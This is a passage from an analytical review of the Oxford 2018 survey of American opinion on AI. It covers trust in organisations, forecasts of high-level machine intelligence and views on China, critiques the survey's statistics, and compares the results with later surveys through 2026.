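These ratings may also reflect Americans' general views of the organisations more than their views on AI. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2016 Pew survey in which an overwhelming majority had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military and in scientists to act in the public interest, while 73% had little or no confidence in elected officials. The Oxford results follow much the same order. Mentioning AI may have lowered the scores, since a later Pew survey found that 83% had confidence in the military in general, compared with 49% in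 the Oxford survey. But Zhang and Dafoe didn't ask respondents about their general confidence in the organisations, and comparing surveys with different answer options provides only weak evidence.

General trust in scientists does not always carry over to a particular technology. Another Pew survey found that only 19% of Americans thought scientists understood the health effects of genetically modified food very well.

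### Tech companies and government

Zhang and Dafoe's 2020 paper examines whether a "general distrust of tech companies" extends to AI. The answers in the table don't show much distrust of tech companies as a category. Americans were almost evenly split on whether these companies would develop AI in the public interest (44% confident, 43% not) and only slightly negative on whether they would manage it well (42% confident, 45% not).

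Microsoft matched the score for tech companies in general on developing AI, and every other score for a named company was lower. Leaving out Facebook, the other four companies averaged 40% for developing AI and 35% for managing it. This gap is odd, because "tech companies" presumably brings to mind the biggest ones, like those named in the survey.

Naming a company may remind people of whatever they dislike about it. The layout of the question may also have mattered. Zhang and Dafoe showed each respondent's five organisations together in a grid. Anyone who rated "tech companies" for developing AI also saw four of the other 14 organisations, and only 126 of the 1,001 possible sets of four contain none of the named companies. About 87% of them therefore saw at least one named company, and some may have taken "tech companies" to mean tech companies other than those shown. One could partly check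 this with the published data by comparing ratings of "tech companies" in grids with and without Facebook.

Americans can seem much more critical of tech companies when a question is worded differently. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2018 Pew survey in which fewer than a third of Americans thought that tech companies do what is right at least most of the time, and more than half thought they had too much power and influence in the economy. Someone can hold both views and still have "a fair amount" of confidence in the companies' work on AI.

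Respondents generally had less confidence in government than in tech companies. On managing AI, tech companies scored 15 points higher than the federal government, a gap far larger than chance would produce. Facebook was the only organization trusted less than the civilian government to build AI, and the only one trusted less than the federal and state governments to manage it.

But the results for "government" depend a good deal on which part of it people were rating. The military is part of the government, and it outscored every company on the first list. The three intelligence and law enforcement agencies scored between 35% and 38%, close to Apple and Google. The lowest scores went to the items with the word "government" in them, which probably made people think of politicians. The second list had no specialist regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration, so it can't show how much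 confidence people would have had in an agency with its own technical staff. (That matters for any argument about who should regulate AI.)

### Facebook

Respondents had particularly little confidence in Facebook to develop AI. 41% had none at all, compared with 27% for the FBI, the next highest share. Only 19% were confident in Facebook, about half the share for Apple, the next lowest company.

The Oxford survey began on 6 June 2018, a bad time for Facebook. That spring, the company had been at the centre of a scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified before Congress on 10 and 11 April, and Cambridge Analytica announced on 2 May that it was closing.

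Zhang and Dafoe argue that distrust of Facebook predated the scandal. In their July 2017 pilot on Mechanical Turk, respondents already had substantially less confidence in Facebook than in other organisations to develop and regulate AI. They also cite commercial polls, one from 2017, that found strong public distrust of Facebook, particularly over personal data.

This is good evidence that the scandal didn't put Facebook in last place, but it doesn't show how much of the gap in June 2018 came from the scandal. Zhang and Dafoe give no figures for the pilot, and even with them a comparison would be rough because Mechanical Turk does not provide a national sample. Confidence in Facebook may have fallen from 30% to 19% in a year, or hardly changed.

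Facebook's low score is also hard to attribute to AI. A respondent who was angry about the company's handling of personal data could have chosen "no confidence" without any view of its AI research, and most respondents probably knew nothing about that research. However, AI systems learn from personal data, and respondents put data privacy at or near the top of the governance challenges, so it seems reasonable to judge a company's AI by how it has treated people's data.

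### Organisations that few people knew

Several of the organisations on the lists were obscure in 2018. Zhang and Dafoe wrote short explanations for some of them, which appeared when a respondent moved the mouse over the name. They wrote that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, promotes the "responsible use of AI", and they described OpenAI as a non-profit with backing from tech investors that "seeks to develop safe AI". The lists included CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, because some policy researchers had proposed a politically neutral AI laboratory modelled on it to reduce competition between rival states.

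These explanations were favorable, while Google and the CIA had no explanations at all. It isn't clear how many people saw them, since respondents had to think to hover over a name, and those answering on a phone had no mouse. The names also contained reassuring words such as "non-profit", "scientific" and "research", so people who had no idea what AAAI was could still have rated it based on those words.

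Many respondents answered "I don't know". About 23% did so for the non-profit, 21% for both the scientific organisation and NATO, and 18% to 19% for the CERN-like organisation and the Partnership on AI. Between 11% and 15% did so for the companies and the American government bodies.

Counting only people who gave a rating changes the ranking. On the second list, tech companies lose their lead, since 48% of these people had confidence in them to manage AI, the same share as for the scientific organisation and the Partnership on AI. On the first list, the non-profit rises from 40% to 52%, about level with tech companies at 51%.

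The 40% result for the non-profit should be read as a rating of non-profits, not of OpenAI, which the survey named only as an example. OpenAI was also still a non-profit at the time. In March 2019, two months after Zhang and Dafoe published their report, it announced that it was restructuring as a partly commercial "capped-profit" company to attract investment.

### Trust and support for AI

Researchers have often found that people who trust the institutions behind a new technology are more willing to accept it. Zhang and Dafoe review this work in their 2020 paper. People who trust scientists and regulators are more accepting of GM food, while people who distrust the food industry and trust environmental watchdogs are more likely to oppose it. Americans saw nanotechnology as riskier if they had less confidence in the industry's business leaders or doubted that government agencies would protect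 them from its hazards.

Zhang and Dafoe looked for the same pattern in support for developing AI and report that they didn't find it. This exploratory analysis worked as follows:

1. Each of the 2,000 respondents had rated five organisations, which gives 10,000 rows of data for each question, one for each rating.
2. Zhang and Dafoe sorted the organisations into four types: US government, international, corporate and other. The last type, which included universities and non-profits, was the baseline.
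3. They ran a regression with support for developing AI, from −2 to 2, as the outcome, and controlled for age, education, party and the other personal traits. Since the same person appears in five rows, they adjusted the standard errors for that.

For confidence in developing AI, the estimates were −0.02 for corporate organisations, −0.01 for international ones and −0.01 for US government ones. For confidence in managing AI, they were −0.03, 0.02 and 0.02, in the same order. None was close to statistically significant. Zhang and Dafoe conclude that trust in none of these types of organisation predicts support for AI, unlike in the studies of GM food and nanotechnology.

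There is a serious problem with this conclusion. The printed results have an estimate for each *type* of organisation but none for the confidence rating itself, and the rating does not seem to have been in the regression at all. The number of terms points the same way. With 19 terms for personal traits, a regression that lets the effect of every trait differ between the four types has 4 × (19 + 1) − 1 = 79 terms besides the intercept. Zhang and Dafoe report exactly 79, which leaves no room for a rating. (Their regression on the 13 governance challenges has the same structure, with 13 × 20 − 1 = 259 terms.)

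If that is the analysis they ran, the result doesn't measure how trust relates to support for AI. Each person's support for AI is the same in all five of their rows, and the organisations they rated were assigned at random. The estimate of −0.02 for corporate organisations means only that people assigned to rate companies were 0.02 points less supportive of AI than people assigned to rate universities and similar organisations. Random assignment keeps that number close to zero however strongly trust and support are related. The intercept of 0.26 also fits this reading, because it is almost identical to the sample's average support for AI, which was 0.25.

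This is an inference from the printed tables, and Zhang and Dafoe may have run a different analysis and described it badly. Until somebody repeats the analysis, it would be unwise to cite the result as evidence that trust doesn't matter for AI. The survey data are public, so repeating it would not take long. One way is to work out how far each person's five ratings were above or below the average for the same five organisations, and then check whether support for AI rises with that number.

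A proper test would still have limits. Five ratings are a rough measure of how trusting someone is, and replacing "don't know" answers with an average would make any link look weaker. A positive result could come from people who give favourable answers to everything, or from people who like AI and therefore think well of those who build it. Much of the work on GM food and nanotechnology measured how risky people thought the technology was, or whether they would buy it, so a different result for "support" would not necessarily contradict those findings.

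### What machine-learning researchers thought

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports AI researchers' answers to similar questions. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, the team emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. One in ten respondents won a $250 gift card. Respondents were more likely than a sample of non-respondents to work in universities (80% against 68%) and had fewer citations. About 91% were men, which is typical of the field.

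The question differed in that researchers had to suppose each organisation was in a position to strongly shape advanced AI, and then say how much they trusted it to do so in the public's best interests. Since they were assuming each organisation had this power, they had no reason to rate the UN lower for being weak.

The table compares average ratings on a scale from 0 (no trust or confidence) to 3 (a great deal). The figures for the public refer to managing AI unless otherwise marked.

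| Organisation | Researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Non-government scientific organisations (such as AAAI) | 2.12 | 1.35 |
| Intergovernmental research organisation (similar to CERN) | 2.08 | 1.27 |
| European Union | 1.98 | – |
| Partnership on AI | 1.89 | 1.35 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | 1.44* |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.24 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 | – |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.20 |
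| Apple | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 1.24 |
| US military | 0.73† | 1.56* |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.91 |

*For developing AI. The public rated a non-profit, with OpenAI as the example.
†Researchers working in the US only.

For organisations on both of the public's lists, Zhang and colleagues average the two ratings, but some of their averages can't be right. They give Facebook 0.78, which is lower than both of its ratings (0.85 and 0.91).

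Their figures also suggest that each "don't know" was replaced with the average for all the organisations on the list, about 1.18 for managing AI, rather than the average for the organisation in question. This pulls the scores of little-known organisations towards that overall average. The Partnership on AI, for example, averaged 1.39 among people with an opinion, but its published average is 1.35. The effect is small compared with the gaps between researchers and the public.

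The public and researchers differed most over the US military, which the public rated among the highest and researchers among the lowest. Only 56 US-based researchers rated it, but the gap of 0.83 is nearly eight times its standard error. Many researchers had heard of, and may have had in mind, a recent dispute over Project Maven, a Defense Department project to analyse images with AI. In 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the project, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In the 2019 survey, 59% of researchers supported that decision and 9% opposed it. While 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics.

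Researchers trusted the UN and scientific organisations far more than the public did. Part of this may come from the question, which removed any doubt about whether the UN could act. Most of the researchers had studied outside the US, but nationality doesn't seem to explain the difference. Those with a first degree from an American university gave the UN 1.73, almost the same as the rest, though there were only 22 of them. Machine-learning researchers belong to the scientific organisations and publish through them, so a high rating is partly a rating of themselves and their colleagues.

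Researchers also distinguished more sharply between companies than the public did. The public gave Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Apple almost the same rating, between 1.20 and 1.24, while researchers gave Microsoft 1.43 and Amazon 0.88. Both groups rated Facebook lowest among the American companies, and the researchers were surveyed well over a year after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

Zhang and colleagues also asked researchers about the 13 governance challenges. On average, researchers rated them slightly less important than the public did (2.40 against 2.54 out of 3). The biggest difference was over the US and China, which researchers rated 1.77 and the public 2.52, but the wording had changed from preventing an "arms race" to reducing the risks of "competition". Zhang and colleagues also suggest that researchers may take these risks seriously but doubt that careful management by companies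 and governments would help.

The public ranked critical AI systems failure last in importance, while researchers ranked it third. The researchers had read a different description, which gave a regional power cut or a market crash as examples instead of the deaths of a tenth of humanity. Their higher ranking is consistent with the idea that many members of the public found the original description far-fetched, though researchers may also know more about how such systems fail.

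The results give mixed support to Zhang's U-shaped curve, in which machine-learning researchers worry more than computing graduates do. Hiring bias is the only challenge that allows a direct comparison. Computing graduates rated it 0.35 points lower than other members of the public with similar traits, and researchers rated it 0.36 points lower than the public as a whole, so there is no sign that researchers worry more about it than graduates do. But 68% of researchers thought that AI safety research should have a higher priority than it did. Many of them were worried, apparently more about failures of the technology than about its effects on hiring or jobs.

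### Confidence in 2026

Americans still have less confidence in government than in AI companies, and not much in either. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) is based on a survey of 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. In the detailed results (Pew Research Center, 2026), 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in August 2024. For US companies developing and using AI responsibly, the figure was 59% both times. These percentages don't show a decline since the Oxford survey of 2018, because Pew offered "some" confidence as a middle answer, which a quarter of people chose for companies, and asked about regulating "effectively" rather than in the public's interest. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats have become more doubtful than Republicans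 about the government's ability to regulate AI. A Republican has been in the White House since January 2025, so many people may be rating whoever is in power. That may have been just as true when the Oxford survey asked about the federal government.

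## Forecasts, support and fears about machines that outperform people

Near the end of the Oxford survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked about high-level machine intelligence, which nobody had yet built. They told respondents that it would exist once machines could "perform almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human", comparing machines with people living today on each task separately. One such task was asking the subtle, common-sense questions that a travel agent might ask. They told respondents to ignore tasks that law or custom reserves for humans, such as serving on a jury.

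Taken literally, this wording describes a less capable machine than it seems to. The median human can't fly an airliner, draft a contract or translate Korean, so a machine that did any of these things passably would beat the median human at it. Few respondents can have read the sentence that closely, and many probably imagined a machine about as clever as a person.

All 2,000 respondents received the same three questions:

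1. How likely was it that high-level machine intelligence would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years?
2. How much did they support or oppose its development?
3. Supposing that it "could be developed one day", how positive or negative did they expect its overall impact on humanity to be in the long run?

### Forecasts for 2028, 2038 and 2068

| By | 25th percentile (%) | Median (%) | 75th percentile (%) | Mean (%) | Don't know or skipped (% of people) |
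|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30 | 54 | 70 | 54 | 13 |
| 2038 | 50 | 70 | 88 | 70 | 14 |
| 2068 | 70 | 88 | 97 | 80 | 16 |

Zhang and Dafoe report that the median respondent saw a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Opinions differed widely about 2028 but much less about 2068, for which 41% of respondents put the chance above 95%.

(A few answers make little sense. Forty-six people put the chance for 2068 below 5%, but only 29 did so for 2038, so some apparently thought that such machines were less likely to exist in 50 years than in 20. That is possible if civilisation collapses in between, but careless clicking seems likelier.)

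### Where the 54% comes from

Nobody could have answered 54%. The question mentions a slider running from 0% to 100%, but the questionnaire lists the same seven bands as for the governance challenges, so the nearest possible answers were 50% and 70%. Zhang and Dafoe don't explain how the median came to fall between the two, but their topline table contains enough to work it out:

1. Leave out everyone who did not know or skipped the question. The average of the remaining answers is 54.1%.
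2. Give that average to the 13% who were left out, as the survey's rule for "don't know" answers requires.
3. Line everyone up from the lowest forecast to the highest and find the person in the middle.

| Answer for 2028 | Counted as (%) | Share of people (%) | Running total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 5% | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5–20% | 12.5 | 8.2 | 12.7 |
| 20–40% | 30 | 14.8 | 27.5 |
| 40–60% | 50 | 20.3 | 47.8 |
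| Don't know or skipped | 54.1 | 13.0 | 60.8 |
| 60–80% | 70 | 21.1 | 81.9 |
| 80–95% | 87.5 | 10.7 | 92.6 |
| More than 95% | 97.5 | 7.4 | 100.0 |

The running total passes 50% in the "don't know" row, so the median respondent, who supposedly predicted 54%, gave no prediction. Among people who did give one, the median answer is the 40–60% band, labelled "equally likely as unlikely".

The same thing happened with the forecast for 2038. The median again falls among the respondents who were assigned the replacement value, which was 70.4% for that year, but this doesn't show because 70.4% rounds to 70%, the middle of the 60–80% band. Only the 88% for 2068 is an answer that respondents chose.

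The typical answer was an even chance of machines that outperform people within ten years. Although 54% is only four points higher, readers could take it to mean that the typical American thought such machines more likely than not. Of those with an opinion, more leaned towards yes than no, with 45% choosing a band above 60% and 32% choosing one below 40%.

The replacement rule also affects a comparison between groups. Respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering had a median of 50% for 2028, against 54% for everyone else, but this gap is just the difference between the middle band and the replacement value. The averages, which are a better guide, were 48% for these graduates and 55% for everyone else, a larger gap than chance would easily produce. The graduates' average rose to 67% for 2038 but only to 69% for 2068. The 2068 average for everyone else was 81%. Perhaps some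 graduates doubted that anyone would ever build such machines.

### The public and the researchers

Zhang and Dafoe compared these forecasts with a survey of specialists that they had also worked on. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. The survey team emailed 1,634 researchers, and 21% responded between May and June 2016.

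To put the two groups on the same footing, Zhang and Dafoe used the researchers' method of combining forecasts:

1. Take one person's three answers, for example 30% by 2028, 50% by 2038 and 70% by 2068.
2. Fit a smooth curve to them that starts at zero and climbs towards 100%. (The curve is the cumulative form of the gamma distribution, and two numbers determine its shape. The method picks the two that bring the curve closest to the three answers.)
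3. Average everyone's curves year by year, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

By this method, the public expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2026 and the researchers by 2061. The gap doesn't depend on the curves, since the researchers' combined forecast was a 10% chance within nine years and the public's average answer was 54% within ten. American researchers may have been even further from the American public, because researchers who took their first degree in North America expected a 50% chance after 74 years, compared with 30 years for those who took it in Asia.

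The public and experts disagreed mostly about the next few decades, and their longer-term forecasts were closer. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. According to Zhang and Dafoe's summary, these experts expected the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach 50% between 2040 and 2050 and 90% by 2075. The public's median forecast was an 88% chance by 2068.

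Another study found the same order but a smaller gap. Zhang and Dafoe cite work by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which the median AI expert expected a 50 percent chance of such machines by 2061 and the median non-expert expected the same chance by 2039. Walsh's non-experts were readers of a news article about AI, so they were presumably more interested in the subject than the average American.

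How seriously to take the public's early date depends on how people used the answer scale. As with the global risks, random answers would also have averaged 50%. Respondents weren't answering at random, because their forecasts rose for later dates, but people can see that a technology is more likely to exist in 50 years than in 10 without knowing anything about AI. Someone who started near the middle of the scale and moved up for each later date would have produced much the same result.

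Zhang and Dafoe could have tested this by asking half the sample about 25, 50 and 100 years instead. People with a real forecast in mind would have given high figures for the first date, while people who simply started in the middle would have said about 50% again, which would have moved the public's expected date to the 2040s.

### Whether the definitions explain the gap

The AI researchers were asked to forecast a harder milestone than the public was. Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition given to the public covered almost all tasks, set no condition on cost and compared machines with the median human. The researchers would therefore be expected to give a later date, but Zhang and Dafoe doubt that the definitions explain the difference between the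 two groups' forecasts.

Their argument that the gap is too large to be explained by wording isn't convincing, because wording alone moved the researchers' own forecasts by more. Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers about the "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Although Grace and colleagues describe this as logically similar to high-level machine intelligence, the researchers' forecast for even odds was 122 years away instead of 45. The difference of 77 years is more than twice the gap between researchers and the public.

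Their other argument comes from the pilot survey on Mechanical Turk in July 2017, which they describe as using the researchers' definition. The definition they print is a different one. It describes "human-level" AI that can complete tasks or make decisions "as successfully as the average human can", which is easier than the researchers' version and arguably easier than the one in the main survey. The pilot's respondents gave median chances of 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067. These results show that another group of Americans also expected capable machines soon. They can't show what the public would have said about machines that do everything better and more cheaply than people. (Zhang also said in her January 2019 interview that the pilot had used the experts' definition, so the mistake isn't confined to one sentence of the report.)

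Better evidence came later from *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which used forecasts from the autumn 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers that had also measured their trust in institutions. This time, most respondents received a definition close to the public's. It required machines to outperform "the median human paid to do that task" on almost all economically relevant tasks, specified as more than 90% of them.

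The researchers' combined forecast gave even odds by 2060. The 2016 answers, analysed the same way, gave 2058. The easier definition therefore made no visible difference, which supports Zhang and Dafoe's conclusion better than either of their own arguments. It doesn't fully settle the matter, because opinion may have changed between the surveys. The 49 people who answered the original question both times moved their forecast from 2062 to 2076, though that shift could be chance. The words "paid to do that task" also matter, because they compare machines with professional translators and pilots, whereas the public's definition, read literally, compares them with people who can't translate or fly.

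The question format probably made the gap between the public's and researchers' forecasts look smaller than it was. Some researchers, like the public, received dates and gave probabilities. Others received probabilities and gave dates, and in 2019 their timelines were 57% shorter. The researchers' combined forecasts average the two formats. If every researcher had received the public's format, the researchers' date would have been later than 2060.

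The public very likely expected machines that outperform people sooner than researchers did, but "35 years sooner" is far too precise. In her interview, Zhang suggested that the public might have a different idea of what AI is, or might not understand what goes into developing it.

### Support for developing it

| Percentage who supported developing | AI | High-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|
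| All respondents | 41 | 31 |
| Men | 47 | 39 |
| Women | 35 | 25 |
| Household income over $100,000 | 59 | 47 |
| Household income under $30,000 | 33 | 24 |
| Computing or programming experience | 58 | 45 |
| No such experience | 31 | 23 |

Respondents were almost evenly divided on developing high-level machine intelligence, which 31% supported and 27% opposed. Another 29% were neutral and 12% did not know. The four-point lead is about the smallest that can be distinguished from a tie with a sample of this size. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average among people with an opinion was 0.01, almost exactly neutral. The average for AI in general was 0.24 higher.

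Support fell by only ten points, which is perhaps surprising given how far the definition goes beyond spam filters and film recommendations. The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.61, and many people may have repeated their general opinion of AI.

The order of the questions could also explain part of the fall. Respondents gave their opinion of AI soon after reading five harmless or useful examples of it. Before they were asked about high-level machine intelligence, they also read about five governance challenges and an AI arms race, and about a quarter saw a warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking about the destruction of civilisation. Zhang and Dafoe chose at random who saw that warning, so the published data can be used to test whether it reduced support.

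Support for high-level machine intelligence was below half in every group that Zhang and Dafoe examined. A regression that included all the personal traits showed greater support among men, people with high incomes and people with computing experience, who had also been more supportive of AI in general. Democrats had been more supportive of AI in general than Republicans, but the two parties did not differ significantly on high-level machine intelligence. Republicans were more supportive of it than independents and people who chose "other". Zhang and Dafoe warn against reading much into these small differences.

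They attach more importance to the gap between men and women, because some writers had claimed that mainly men worry about advanced AI. One version appeals to evolutionary psychology. Another holds that men can afford to worry about distant dangers because present harms, such as biased algorithms, seldom affect them. Among ordinary Americans, women were 14 points less likely than men to support advanced AI, which is hard to reconcile with either version. But they were also 12 points less likely to support AI of any kind, so most of the difference probably has little to do with machines that outperform people. The result also doesn't explain why the best-known people warning about such machines were mostly men, which may be all the claim was meant to explain.

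Zhang and Dafoe then reran the regression, holding constant each person's support for AI in general. People aged 73 or older were now more supportive of high-level machine intelligence than younger people, and college graduates were less supportive than people with a high school education. The second result compares graduates and non-graduates who liked AI equally well, so it doesn't mean that graduates were less supportive overall. Graduates may have distinguished more sharply between AI in general and high-level machine intelligence. With 19 terms in the regression, however, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so both findings need to be replicated.

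### Good or bad for humanity

More people expected high-level machine intelligence to be bad for humanity (34%) than good (27%), a gap too large to attribute to chance. Another 21% expected a more or less neutral outcome, and 18% did not know.

The researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2019 answered a similar question, but they divided 100% among the five outcomes instead of choosing one. The table shows the median probability they gave to each outcome.

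| Outcome | Public, 2018: people who chose it (%) | Researchers, 2016: median probability (%) | Researchers, 2019: median probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| On balance good | 21 | 25 | 27 |
| More or less neutral | 21 | 20 | 16 |
| On balance bad | 22 | 10 | 10 |
| Extremely bad | 12 | 5 | 2 |

Zhang and Dafoe also give the researchers' average probabilities for 2016, which were 27% for an extremely good outcome and 9% for an extremely bad one. The 9% average is well above the median of 5% because a minority of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a high probability.

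The public's 12% and the researchers' 9% can't be compared directly as measures of fear, because the first is the share of people who chose the worst outcome as the one they expected, while the second is the probability that researchers gave it. If every American had put the chance of the worst outcome at 9%, hardly anyone would have chosen it, and the public's figure would have been close to zero. If instead the 12% who chose it gave it a 60% chance and everyone else gave it 10%, the public's average would be 0.12 × 60 + 0.88 × 10 = 16%, nearly twice the researchers'. We can't tell from the survey which of these cases is closer to the truth.

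The full wording of the answer that 12% chose was "Extremely bad, possibly human extinction". Someone who feared permanent dictatorship or mass poverty could also have chosen it, so the 12% is not the share of Americans who expected human extinction.

Zhang and Dafoe made one comparison on a common scale, scoring the outcomes from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good) and calculating an expected value for each researcher. The researchers' average was 0.08, against −0.17 for the public. The direction of the difference must be right, but 0.08 looks too low. The two extreme outcomes alone add 2 × (0.27 − 0.09) = 0.36, and the median researcher thought "on balance good" more likely than "on balance bad", so around 0.4 seems more plausible. Dividing 0.4 by five, the number of outcomes, gives 0.08, so Zhang and Dafoe may have averaged over the outcomes instead of adding them up. If so, the public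 and the researchers were further apart than reported.

Respondents who expected a good outcome mostly supported development, with a correlation of 0.69 between the two answers. But 34% of respondents expected harm and only 27% opposed development, so at least 7% expected harm and did not oppose it. Similarly, 31.4% supported development and only 26.6% expected it to do good, so at least 4.8% supported it without expecting a good outcome. Some of these respondents may have thought that such machines were inevitable.

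### The inference of an 80% risk

Zhang and Dafoe calculated an 80% risk of global harm if machines that outperform people arrive within ten years. They divided the 45% chance that respondents gave to harm from AI by the 54% chance that respondents gave to such machines arriving in that time (0.45 / 0.54 = 0.83). This calculation assumes people believe that only such machines could cause harm on that scale.

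This calculation is flawed because it can treat people with no opinion as certain of disaster. Someone who answers 50% to both questions, meaning "no idea", gets a result of 0.50 / 0.50 = 1. Both of the survey's averages are close to 50%, so a high result was almost guaranteed.

The assumption behind the sum is doubtful too. If *h* is the chance of harm with high-level machine intelligence and *w* the chance of harm without it, then

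0.45 = 0.54*h* + 0.46*w*

Zhang and Dafoe set *w* to zero, but ordinary AI could also cause widespread harm by putting many people out of work or helping to start a war. If people put the chance of harm from ordinary AI at 30%, *h* falls to (0.45 − 0.138) / 0.54 = 58%. If they think high-level machine intelligence makes no difference to the chance of harm, *h* falls to 45%.

Respondents were also asked more directly what such machines would do to humanity, and 34% expected a bad outcome. This doesn't strictly contradict an 80% risk of global harm, since a technology could harm a tenth of the world and still do more good than harm. But people who believed the risk was that high would surely have been more pessimistic.

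Zhang and Dafoe state their assumption openly, mention that people may expect the harm to come years after the machines do, and call for more research. A simple check is possible with the published data, because 573 people answered questions about both harm from AI by 2028 and high-level machine intelligence by 2028. Under the assumption, none of them should rate the harm as more likely than the machine intelligence.

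### Forecasts since 2018

In the years after the Oxford survey, researchers' forecasts moved much closer to the public's. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, AI researchers surveyed in 2022 still gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2060, but those in a similar 2023 survey gave even odds by 2047. A 13-year shift in about a year suggests that the earlier forecasts were not firmly grounded. Zhang and colleagues had already found signs of this. Between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, researchers' expected date for an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, while their date for high-level machine intelligence stayed the same.

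Researchers' fears are also better documented now. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites a survey of 2,778 researchers in which most were optimistic, but between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of consequences as serious as human extinction. That range includes people who think a disaster is possible but don't expect it, whereas the Oxford survey's 12% covers only those who expect one.

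Some specialists now expect even more than the public did in 2018. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for the AI 2027 scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean a system that a company would rather depend on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as in the past.

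The public's 54% for 2028 falls inside that range, but the two forecasts concern different things. Lifland and colleagues compare AI with top experts, a far higher standard than the Oxford survey's median human. But they describe AI that can automate all white-collar work, while the Oxford definition covered almost every kind of economically relevant work, including physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing. A system could therefore meet their standard without meeting the Oxford survey's.

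If machines of this kind arrive by 2028, the forecasts ordinary Americans made in 2018 will have been much closer than those researchers made in 2016. That wouldn't show that the public understood AI better, since people with no view at all would also have averaged about 50%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that the general public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political events, had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

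Another American survey, from about 2023, shows how much answers about extinction depend on the question. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports median forecasts of two years for artificial general intelligence and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. Many specialists would treat artificial general intelligence and human-level AI as nearly the same thing, so respondents probably had no clear idea of the terms. In the same survey, 48% were concerned that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", four times the share that chose the worst outcome in the Oxford survey. Fears may well have grown in five years, but the AIMS respondents were also reacting to a statement about extinction, while the Oxford respondents chose among five outcomes, most of them milder. When the AIMS statement mentioned only "the possibility" that AI would end the human race, 52% were concerned.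 That is a much weaker claim than saying extinction is likely, so the four-point difference suggests that most people were expressing a general worry about AI and paying little attention to the odds.

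## Military competition and cooperation with China

In the Oxford survey, about half of the people who rated the US military had confidence in it to develop AI in the public interest. Zhang and Dafoe also asked respondents whether the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, and whether it should work with China to avoid an arms race. About half agreed with each proposal, and answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated.

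### Which country was ahead

Zhang and Dafoe first ran an experiment in which they asked a random half of the sample to rate the US in AI research and development "compared with other industrialized countries", and asked the other half the same question about China.

| Rating | US (988 people, %) | China (1,012 people, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Best in the world | 10 | 7 |
| Above average | 36 | 45 |
| Average | 26 | 17 |
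| Below average | 5 | 4 |
| I don't know | 23 | 27 |

The top two answers add up to 46% for the US and 53% for China, a gap slightly too large to be explained by chance. *Appendix C* gives the difference as 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 3 (*p* = 0.01). The gap is wider among people with an opinion, at 60% for the US and 72% for China.

Each respondent rated only one country, so the answers don't show how many people thought China was ahead. Someone who would have rated both countries "above average" could still have thought either one was ahead.

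In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter on these questions in the Center for the Governance of AI's Oxford report, Zhang and Dafoe conclude that Americans underestimate both the US and China. They note, for example, that 34% of paper presenters at a leading AI conference in 2017 worked at American institutions and 23% at Chinese ones. But those figures put China second, so people who called China "above average" were right. Any error was in the ratings of the US, and it may have had little to do with AI, because the chapter also cites a Pew survey in which only 15% of the public thought that American scientific achievements in general were the best in the world.

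Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which Americans compared China and the US directly. In that survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the US was, 18% considered them about equal, and 33% were not sure. The change of question format alone could have produced much of the large apparent increase in China's lead since 2018.

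### The arms-race experiment

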